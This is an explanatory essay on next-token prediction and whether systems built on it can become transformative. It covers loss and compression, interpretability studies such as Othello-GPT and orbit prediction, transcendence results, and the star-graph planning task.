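# Next-Token Prediction and Transformative AI: What Chain-of-Thought and Code Execution Change

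## Next-token prediction and the dispute about it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such networks. Developers first train the network on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, solely to predict what comes next. Then they train it further and add other software around it. People who accept this description still disagree sharply about where it can lead. Some hold that a system founded on text prediction can only recombine what people have already written. Others expect such systems to do original research and to change the economy as much as industrialisation did. Much of the dispute is about what "next-token prediction" covers, so it helps to begin with the mechanism.

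### Tokens, the forward pass and the loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input to a prediction for one token. A transformer, the most widely used type of network, passes the input through a fixed number of layers and then gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook, illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

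Training compares these probabilities with the actual text. If the next word really is "all", the loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to "all". How the model spread the rest of its bets makes no difference. The loss is zero for a prediction that was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Suppose the text continues "all the fish". The textbook's example gives "the" a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in place, and we can invent a figure of 0.90 for "fish". With logarithms to base 2, which measure the loss in bits:

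| True next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| the | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| fish | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The average loss is 0.57 bits per token. If the text had continued with "that", the first loss would have been 3.64 bits. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts all the network's weights to lower the average loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens for the largest models. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. A model with only this training is called a base model.

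### The chain rule

Multiply the three probabilities in the table and the result is 0.30, which is the probability the model gives to the whole phrase "all the fish" after that opening. This is the chain rule of probability:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The bar means "given", and the pattern continues for texts of any length. The rule is an identity, so it holds for every distribution over texts, including the distribution of correct proofs or of a good chemist's lab notes. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) therefore states as fact that, for any distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor can represent it exactly. This rebuts the complaint that a machine cannot plan simply because it emits one word at a time.

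It can still make some texts very hard to compute. One example is text that consists of a large number followed by its prime factors. A program can produce this easily by picking the primes first, multiplying them, and printing the product in front. A generator that works only from the text so far must print the number and then factor it, and *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) cites a result that no efficient generator of this kind can succeed unless factoring is easy. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that if factoring is hard on average, as cryptographers commonly assume, then for long enough numbers the output of any ordinary language model is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the target, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

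The obstacle disappears if the text gives the primes before their product. So what a token-by-token generator can do with limited computation depends on the order in which it writes things and on whether it is allowed to write anything before the answer.

### Three senses of "next-token predictor"

"Next-token prediction" can refer to a training objective. During training, the model always receives the true earlier tokens, even if it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. For example, if the model assigned a high probability to "your" after "So long and thanks for", it still predicts the following word from the true text, "So long and thanks for all".

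The phrase can also refer to a way of producing text. In autoregressive generation, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the input, and runs another forward pass on the longer text. Because the model is now continuing its own output instead of a true text, an early mistake stays in the input. This is the basis of a well-known argument that errors compound over long outputs. Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing training from generation, because a model that fails during generation may have learned accurate predictions and gone astray on its own output, or it may never have learned them. The distinction also applies to models that developers have further trained by reward, which still write one token at a time even though their latest objective was not to match a given text.

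Another claim, often called "pattern completion", is about the model's internal computation. It holds that the model continues a text from regularities in its training data, without working out the answer to the case at hand. This may be true of a particular model on a particular task, but neither the training objective nor the way the model produces text implies it. Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* by noting that selection for reproduction shaped the human brain, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction.

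The analogy shows that an objective does not dictate a mechanism, but finding out which mechanism a given model has requires examining the model. Alexander describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a plain case of next-token prediction. The model represented quantities such as the position in the line as points on helix-like curves in a six-dimensional space, and compared them by, in effect, rotating the curves. This computation is modest, but it is very different from looking up which word tends to follow which in a table. The finding does not establish how the same model handles a proof.

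### How developers build a current system

A base model makes a poor assistant. In a 2026 column for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes typing "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early, small OpenAI model. GPT-2 continued the question as if it were the start of a sentence, adding invented political history. It is a weak model, but the behaviour follows from the objective, because in ordinary text words like these are often not followed by an answer.

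Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages. In instruction tuning, developers continue training with the same loss on requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people usually compare two responses to the same request, and training by reward makes the preferred kind more likely. More recently, developers have also rewarded models when an automatic check finds their answers correct. Models with much of this training, known as reasoning models, write a long chain of thought before they answer. This is a series of intermediate steps that the model then takes as input.

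Ordinary software around the model can run programs, open files and set many copies of a model to work on parts of one problem. A model that acts through such software over many steps is usually called an agent. While Piper was working on the column, Claude was editing the code of a video game in another window. When the game crashed, Claude found the screenshot of the error on the desktop, read the message and fixed the fault. Claude still produced all of its output one token at a time, but some of those tokens were commands that a computer carried out, and the results were added to the text Claude used to predict later tokens.

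"The paradigm" may therefore mean the prediction objective alone or this whole system. Someone who points to an agent with a code interpreter does not necessarily contradict someone who doubts that text prediction will ever yield a scientific discovery.

Some disagreement remains after this clarification. Piper holds that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see comes from the work done after the prediction stage. A reader replied in the comments on the column that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that nearly all the information is already in the base model. The reader is right about how the text is produced, but the two make opposite empirical claims about where the ability comes from. Figures in a 2024 New Atlantis essay, *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, support the reader, at least for early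 chatbots. The base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 90 percent on a microeconomics exam for high-school students, and the version trained on human preferences scored 77 percent. Across a broad set of benchmarks, the two versions scored about the same. Preference training seems to have made GPT-4 much easier to use without adding much knowledge, though training that rewards correct answers could work differently.

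### From Shannon to the "stochastic parrot"

The idea of predicting text is older than any computer that could make use of it. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding work of information theory, treated a source of text as a stochastic process that emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the preceding symbols. He set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". He then used such processes to produce imitation English. Choosing letters with equal probability gave gibberish, choosing each letter based on the two before it gave near-words such as "grocid" and "demonstures", and choosing each word based on the one before it gave "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". The resemblance to English grew at every step.

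Three years later, Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* used a person as the predictor. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and was told the right letter after each miss, much as a model is under teacher forcing. In the sample Shannon printed, 89 of 129 guesses were right. With no preceding letters, the best guess, a space, is right about 18 percent of the time, but a subject who knew the preceding 100 letters was right on the first try in 80 cases out of 100. From scores like these, Shannon estimated that literary English carries about one bit of information per letter, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. A language model's training loss measures the same kind of uncertainty, with the network as the predictor.

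The table of word pairs that produced the "frontal attack" and the literate adult who guessed the passage were both next-symbol predictors. The table recorded only which words follow which, while the adult drew on grammar, idiom and, presumably, some idea of what the passage was about. The present dispute is about which of them a large language model resembles, and calling the model a next-token predictor doesn't settle it, because the description fits both.

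*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that language models have no access to meaning. Much of the paper concerns the energy use of ever larger models and the biases in their training data, but its title phrase rests on this argument. A language pairs forms with meanings, the paper argues, and the training text contains only the forms. Readers supply the coherence they find in a model's output, because people habitually attribute intentions to whoever wrote what they are reading. As evidence, the paper cites studies in which researchers removed incidental cues from tests of language understanding and showed that models had been relying on them. It concludes that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to their meaning.

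They were writing about models such as BERT and GPT-3, before developers routinely trained models to follow instructions or gave them tools. According to The New Atlantis, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds a related view, that these models lack a generative model of the world, and sceptics like him therefore expect more training to bring better approximations of existing knowledge but no further leap.

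The parrot charge is hard to sustain if taken literally. Rothschild (2024) makes this case in *Language and Thought*, a philosopher's study of what language models reveal about thinking. He observes that pure copying requires the prompt and the reply to appear together in the training data as a single sequence, and there is far too little text in the world for that to explain ordinary use. Even choosing which remembered passage suits a new question is a difficult inference. Rothschild also grants that the models of 2024 were weak at careful logic, mathematics and long arguments. This leaves a milder charge, that models fluently blend familiar patterns but fail when a problem needs exact work.

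Bender and colleagues' thesis about communicative intent could be entirely correct even about a system that proves theorems. The proofs of long-open problems that AI systems found in 2026 therefore don't count against it, but anyone who says that such systems only recombine old text has to explain those proofs.

### Transformative capability

The word "transformative" has a specific origin. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition lists three ways to qualify:

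- AI systems could perform, unaided, all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- They could do, unaided and at similar cost to human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver.

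An AI system does not need consciousness or the full range of human abilities to be transformative. It could qualify by greatly speeding up a few important sciences, even if it were useless elsewhere. One can therefore think that language models understand nothing and still expect them to be transformative, or think that they do understand and not expect this.

Karnofsky's standard for transformative AI is high, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Businesses were already saying that AI was transforming their organisations, and governments with enough money could already run mass surveillance. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) judged that such effects fell far short of that standard.

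That standard is hard to apply early, because historians recognise a transition afterwards, and it depends on prices, laws and politics as well as on machines. Transformative capability is a narrower notion, meaning enough ability to change the economy or the pace of research on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not people have yet put it to use. Whether systems that start from text prediction can reach it depends on several questions that are easier to answer.

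- What does a network have to represent internally in order to predict text well?
- Are there tasks, even simple ones, that teacher forcing fails to teach?
- How much more can a model compute when it writes out intermediate steps, and do its answers really depend on them?
- Does rewarding correct answers create new abilities, or does it bring out what the base model could already do?
- When an interpreter runs the code or a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof) tests the argument, how much of the result is due to the model, and is any of it new knowledge?
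- Much valuable work has no cheap automatic check. Do the gains carry over to it?

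## What a model must learn to predict text well

Some researchers argue that a model can keep improving at next-token prediction only by learning about the people and events that the text came from.

### The argument from prediction to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the argument in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever replied that predicting a token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He granted that the process is statistics, but said that to compress the statistics of human writing, a model has to capture what produces them, namely people with thoughts, feelings and ideas.

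Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so the task can demand more ability than the writers had. A number followed by its prime factors is one example, and Yudkowsky adds others. Someone can put a password through a hash function, which is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, and post the result followed by the password. Predicting the password then means reversing the function. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model would have to foresee what the experiment showed, which the scientists only had to report. Even predicting a person's mistakes requires knowing that person well enough to expect each particular error.

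Some readers objected in the comments that the essay shifts from a claim about the training task to a claim about the resulting system. One also pointed out that the difficulty of a task depends on the score required, and that predicting text nearly perfectly is far harder than being a typical human. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model passes the human level. This reading is correct, so human-written text does not set a human ceiling on what the loss rewards, though how far any actual network will get remains an open question.

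### A multiplication that is not in the training data

The argument is strongest for arithmetic. Suppose the training text contains many products of four-digit numbers, but not 4,817 × 3,962 = 19,084,954, and suppose each digit is one token. A model that has learned only that eight digits come next has to spread its probability evenly over ten possibilities for each digit, so its loss is 3.32 bits per digit, or about 27 bits in total.

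Cheap regularities help a little. The last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and rounding the problem to 4.8 × 4 gives 19 as the first two digits. That leaves five digits in the middle and 16.6 bits of loss. Memorised products are no use for a pair that never appeared, and although a large network might conceivably store all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, there are about 8 × 10²³ pairs of twelve-digit ones. To remove the rest of the loss, the model has to do something equivalent to multiplying. Pattern completion has a measurable cost here. (Whether a network can do the whole sum in one forward pass is a separate problem.)

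The added loss from not learning to multiply may be too small to matter, though. If one token in a million is a middle digit of an unseen product, perfect multiplication lowers the average loss by about 0.000003 bits per token. Gradient descent can reduce the loss much more by improving predictions of grammar and common facts.

A low average can also hide large errors on the tokens that matter most. Imagine a solution of 1,000 tokens in which five tokens decide whether it is correct, and a model that predicts the other 995 perfectly:

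| Probability of the right token at each of the five points | Average loss over the solution | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 bits | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 bits | 3 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.0008 bits | 59 percent |

All three average losses are tiny, yet the first model almost never solves the problem and the third usually does.

In real chains of thought, the least probable tokens can be a better guide to whether a chain is correct than the average over all its tokens. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the probabilities that Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, gave to its own tokens could separate its correct chains from its incorrect ones. Each measure's score is the chance that it ranks a random correct chain above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaging over the whole chain, typically more than 7,000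 tokens, scored 0.72 across the tasks, while using only the 100 least probable tokens scored 0.78. On logic puzzles, this change raised the score from 0.74 to 0.90. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it made almost no difference, and with a related measure of uncertainty it made the score much worse.

### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's phrase about compressing statistics can be taken literally. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains how arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns any next-token predictor into a program that compresses files without losing information. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part in the same way for the following token, and so on.

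In the earlier example, "all the fish", the word "all" narrows the interval to 0.44 of its width, "the" to 0.77 of that, and "fish" to 0.90 of what is left, so the final width is 0.305. The coder stores a binary fraction that falls inside this interval. A narrower interval takes more binary digits to specify, and this one takes −log₂ 0.305 = 1.71 bits, plus at most two bits of rounding for the entire text. Anyone with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the words.

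The 1.71 bits is also the sum of the losses for those three words (1.18, 0.38 and 0.15). Apart from rounding, a model's total loss on a text equals the size of the file it would compress that text to, so lowering the loss makes the file smaller.

A theoretical result supports the hope that good compression leads to the process behind the data. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that combines the forecasts of every possible program, giving a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Its total loss exceeds that of any single program by at most that program's length. So if the true rule behind a sequence can be written in 1,000 bits of code, the ideal predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more than a predictor that knows the rule from the start, however long the sequence is. But no computer can run this ideal predictor, and the result gives no guarantee about a network of fixed size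 trained by gradient descent.

Delétang and colleagues also used language models to compress images and speech. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, shrank image patches to 43.4 percent of their original size, compared with 58.5 percent for PNG, a format designed for images. It shrank recorded speech to 16.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for FLAC, a format designed for audio. Much smaller transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the images about twice as large, so not every text predictor can compress other kinds of data.

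These figures exclude the model's size. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, reduces a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of its original size, but the compressed file and the weights together take up about 14 gigabytes. The audio result has also held up poorly on better recordings. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, found that Llama 2 compressed audio less well than FLAC on every dataset except one of low-fidelity speech. Networks they trained on audio did better than FLAC at 8 and 16 bits per sample but worse at 24 bits, where much of the extra detail may be noise.

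The link between prediction and compression is exact, but how well a model compresses text does not show which regularities it has found. The file compressor gzip, for example, works largely by matching repeated strings, and it shrinks Wikipedia to 32 percent of its original size without representing anything the articles are about.

### What researchers have found inside models

To learn what a network represents, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction. Kenneth Li and colleagues described a much-discussed example in 2023. They trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take the network's activations as input, and the probes could identify which squares were empty and the colour of the disc on each of the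 others. When the researchers altered the activations to encode a different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board. This second experiment is stronger evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its predictions.

Researchers at Anthropic applied a related approach to a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable approximation of parts of the network and traced which internal features influenced which. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and contributed to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had combined two facts, that Dallas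 is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, without writing the first one down.

Another test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, and the line then led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". Next-token training can teach this kind of planning because the rhyme affects the words before it, so a model that has guessed the last word of a line can predict the earlier ones better. The Anthropic researchers cautioned that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

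*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. The researchers trained models on a domain, gave them small new tasks in it, and checked whether they generalised as if they were using its real structure. For Othello, they labelled each board 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on 100 examples. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should give the same label for each order. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that predicted legal moves 99.9 percent of the time scored 0.70, while one with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reproduce the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Such models seem to have learned enough about the board to work out which moves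 are legal, which is all they were originally trained to predict.

The training may still have taught the transformer a lot about the board. In the same study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to judge which colour had more discs, and it reached 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for the network without earlier training.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer to predict each next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force between two bodies. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They used a program to search for the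 formula that best matched the transformer's force predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, the program returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One of them, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), depends on a mass, m₁, but not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor that had the true masses and positions.

A network can predict orbits well without representing forces. Planets move in ellipses, as Kepler found before Newton explained why, so a network can fit an ellipse to a planet's earlier positions and continue the curve. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that transformers do this under some conditions and represent forces under others.

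Liu and colleagues traced part of the original failure to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its token representations gave only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates and added a little noise to the training inputs, which kept errors from building up. With 100 past positions as input, their network encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). The reverse was true when they limited the input to the two most recent positions, which are all that Newton's equation needs if the time steps are short (0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse).

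In this setting, the network with the longer input represented the force less well but predicted future positions more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

This suggests a correction to Sutskever's claim. The network did have to learn something real about orbits, but more than one accurate description was available, and training favoured the one that best predicted the training data. The difference matters when the task changes, because an ellipse is little help in working out the force on a planet or the path of a spacecraft firing its engine. Liu and colleagues obtained the Newtonian version by limiting the input to two positions, a limit they chose because they already knew the physics.

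Language models have an advantage over these networks because their training text states Newton's law outright, but a model that can recite the law may still fail to recognise where it applies. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and the force at a few of them, then asked for the missing values without saying that these were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

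### How far ahead models look

The rhyme experiment showed a model planning one line of verse. Xu and colleagues tried to measure how far ahead models plan in general. They trained small add-on networks to predict later parts of a chain of thought from the activations at a single token.

The strongest results came from a model with 7 billion weights, trained with reinforcement learning on the test tasks themselves to make planning as likely as possible. For each of the next two tokens, the probe's five best guesses included the actual token more than half the time. Accuracy fell for later tokens, except on tasks with formulaic solutions. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B, which had no such training.

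Guessing exact words is a harsh test of planning, since people often know where a sentence is going without knowing which word will come four words later. Another of their tests avoids this problem by using a question with only two possible answers: whether a digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a list. As the model counted through the list in writing, a probe for the final answer scored about 0.5, no better than chance, until the model had counted the last digit. Then the score jumped to 0.97. The model was evidently using the written count to work out the answer, not just explaining an answer it already had. On easier general-knowledge questions, the probe could detect some sign of the answer early, but it was less accurate than the model was when told to reply at once.

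A model can write down a long plan and then read it, so it does not have to hold the plan in its activations. Limited foresight does more harm when the first token depends on something far ahead, as in the star-graph puzzles of the next section.

### How a predictor can outperform its sources

A system trained to predict people can outperform them in at least one well-understood way, contrary to Patel's suggestion to Sutskever that it can at best match them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model scoring higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data, and shows how this can happen.

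Suppose that in every position chess experts choose the right move 60 percent of the time and spread their errors over many other moves. A model that learns this distribution exactly and picks moves according to it is also right 60 percent of the time. If it always takes the most likely move instead, it is right every time, because the experts choose the right move more often than any single wrong one. This would work even if the experts were right only 30 percent of the time, as long as no wrong move were as common as the right one. But if 60 percent of them chose the same wrong move, the model would choose it every time.

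Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the likeliest tokens. Software divides the model's scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so at a temperature near zero almost all the probability goes to the likeliest token. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without lowering the temperature, a model that fits its data perfectly cannot beat the best expert, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. The proof assumes that every expert contributes equally in every position.

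They tested the idea with transformers trained on written records of online chess games, again without the rules or a view of the board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both played at a rating of around 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players. Its training data contained less varied moves, and the researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a stronger player who makes random mistakes, while a player rated 1500 does not. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, and by more than five in some positions. This is consistent with weak players choosing reasonable moves until they blunder at a critical moment, and with the vote removing the blunder.

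A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds two ways for a model to outperform its sources. The researchers trained models on statements that simulated experts made about a fictional world.

- Voting worked there too. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors, the model got more than 80 percent of them right.
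- The model could also gain from specialists. When each expert knew as little as 1 percent of the facts but wrote mainly about those, a model trained on enough experts was almost perfectly accurate, even if the experts shared misconceptions about everything else.
- Combining facts that no single expert knew together was much harder. The model answered 34 percent of such questions, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut, and passed 60 percent when it wrote out the linking fact first.

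Broad knowledge of the second kind is valuable, and it is probably much of why a chatbot seems to know more than any one person. The third kind can produce a new statement, one that nobody who wrote the training data could have made.

Voting cannot produce a move that no expert would make, because a model that matches the experts' distribution gives that move a probability of zero, and lowering the temperature leaves it at zero. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills. Real networks generalise to positions that nobody has played, so they are not strictly confined to moves in the data, but any originality there has to come from generalisation rather than from voting.

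Sutskever's original answer to Patel relied on this kind of generalisation. He argued that a good enough model of ordinary people could predict what someone with far greater insight would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". By their second interview (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025), he was describing generalisation as the most fundamental weakness of current models, which he said generalise "dramatically worse than people".

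AlphaZero, which Zhang and colleagues mention for contrast, found strong chess moves that people had not played. It learned from the results of games against itself, with no human games to imitate, and far surpassed the leading chess program of its day. Its training rewarded moves that helped it win, so a good move could become more probable even if no expert had ever chosen it.

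## Planning tasks that next-token training fails to teach

A model could predict single tokens very accurately and still fail at long answers. The best-known argument for this comes from Yann LeCun. If each token is wrong with probability e, and a single wrong token ruins the answer, then an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.01, the chance of a right answer is about 13% at 200 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 at 1,000 tokens.

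But the chains of thought that Xu and colleagues examined were typically longer than 7,000 tokens, and some were correct. Either the error rate was far below 0.01 or the formula does not fit these chains.

The formula treats errors as independent and equally likely everywhere. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that it is accurate only under that condition, which a transformer reading back over its own output does not meet. As in the earlier example of a 1,000-token solution, a few tokens may carry nearly all the risk. If only 10 of the 200 do, at 0.01 each, the chance of an error is about 10 percent. Dependence can also make matters worse, because a model that has seen only true texts in training has had no practice at continuing from a mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models the damage from an error as proportional to how strongly later tokens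 depend on it. On this account, errors in code stay local, while one early error can spoil a whole poem. (The contrast seems too neat, since a faulty function at the top of a program affects everything that calls it.)

The formula also assumes that only one text is correct, although most questions allow many wordings and most theorems have several proofs. It also assumes that the model can't recover from an error. Suppose the model writes its 200 tokens in ten blocks of 20 and can try each block up to three times, with a perfect checker detecting any errors. Each try at a block is right with probability 0.82, so all three tries fail only 0.6 percent of the time, and the whole answer is right with probability 0.94 instead of 0.13.

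Bachmann and Nagarajan regard compounding errors as a failure to carry out a plan. A model that is 99 percent accurate at every step has learned the task, and software that checks its work and backtracks may be able to recover the right answer. Their deeper objection is that teacher forcing may never produce such a model.

### The star-graph task

They built a puzzle to show this. Several paths lead outward from a central node, and the model has to write out the path that ends at a given goal. Here is a small one:

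```
        2 → 9 → 4
      ↗
    5
      ↘
        7 → 1 → 8
```

The prompt lists the edges in random order (1→8, 5→2, 9→4, 7→1, 2→9, 5→7), then gives the start, 5, and the goal, 8. The correct answer is 5, 7, 1, 8. It is easy to find by working backwards, because the only edge into 8 comes from 1, the only edge into 1 comes from 7, and the only edge into 7 comes from the start.

Under teacher forcing, though, each prediction comes with the true answer so far:

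| Token to predict | Answer so far | What the model can copy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Nothing useful, since two edges leave 5 |
| 1 | 5, 7 | The edge 7→1 |
| 8 | 5, 7, 1 | The edge 1→8 |

The model can predict the last two tokens without planning, by finding the edge that begins with the latest node and copying its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. The model learns the trick quickly through gradient descent, and the loss on those tokens drops to nearly zero.

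The network still has to learn only the first choice, where guessing between two paths gives a loss of 1 bit. To choose correctly, it has to chain two backward look-ups, from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 7. The answer contains both 1 and 7, so it could have taught the look-ups one at a time. But the network already predicts 1 by copying, so training no longer teaches it that 1 comes before 8. It now has to get both look-ups right before its predictions improve, because getting only one right is no better than guessing. If each of four steps could be any of ten operations, there would be 10,000 combinations to search, with no signal that a partly correct combination was closer. The paper proves that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps, under assumptions that it acknowledges can fail. In this puzzle, every step is the same look-up, so a network inclined to repeat one operation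 would have far less to search.

Each model was trained on 200,000 random graphs of one shape, with node labels from 0 to 99, and then tested on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-2 Large, pretrained on ordinary text, solved 48.9 percent of graphs with two paths of five nodes and 19.4 percent of graphs with five paths, about what picking a path at random would score. A small transformer trained from scratch did about the same, as did Mamba, which has a different architecture.

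Further tests support the explanation. When the researchers began an answer with a random neighbour of the start, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When given the correct first node, a small transformer was nearly always right about the rest, even on paths of length 40, so compounding errors did not cause the failure. GPT-2 Large trained on the first node alone still scored 50.2 percent with two paths. The copying trick therefore removes the help that the other nodes could have given in learning the first node, rather than making that node harder in itself.

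Checking software could rescue a model in this state on Bachmann and Nagarajan's own puzzle, although they say that no such software can. A program could sample a path, check whether it ends at the goal, and try again if it doesn't, which would take about five attempts with five paths. This method becomes impractical when a task requires many such choices in a row, because ten choices with five options each make nearly ten million combinations.

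### Hiding or reversing the answer

If revealing the earlier tokens of the answer during training causes the failure, hiding them should help. Teacherless training replaces those tokens with copies of a meaningless placeholder, so the model has to predict the entire path from the prompt. The researchers also tried leaving the tokens visible but reversing the answer to run from the goal to the start. The table gives the percentage of new graphs that GPT-2 Large solved.

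| Graph | Standard training | Hidden answer | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With the answer hidden, the model became accurate on the later nodes before the earlier ones, as expected if it was working back from the goal. But learning this way is hard. In most of the failures, the model could not fit even its training examples. Of the two networks trained from scratch, only the transformer succeeded, and only on the easiest graph. Reversal worked in nearly every case because each node then follows from the previous one by a single look-up. The network could do each step of the task, but standard training failed to teach it to do all the steps silently before writing the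 first node.

### How general is the failure?

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and then varied the puzzle to find its cause. Part of the difficulty came from the prompt's layout. When the edges of each path stayed together and in order, and the question came before the graph, small transformers of the kind used in chatbots learned the task in all 11 trials, with two to five paths. This version is easier than it looks, because the first node is always a fixed number of positions before the goal. When the edges were shuffled, putting the question before the graph made no difference.

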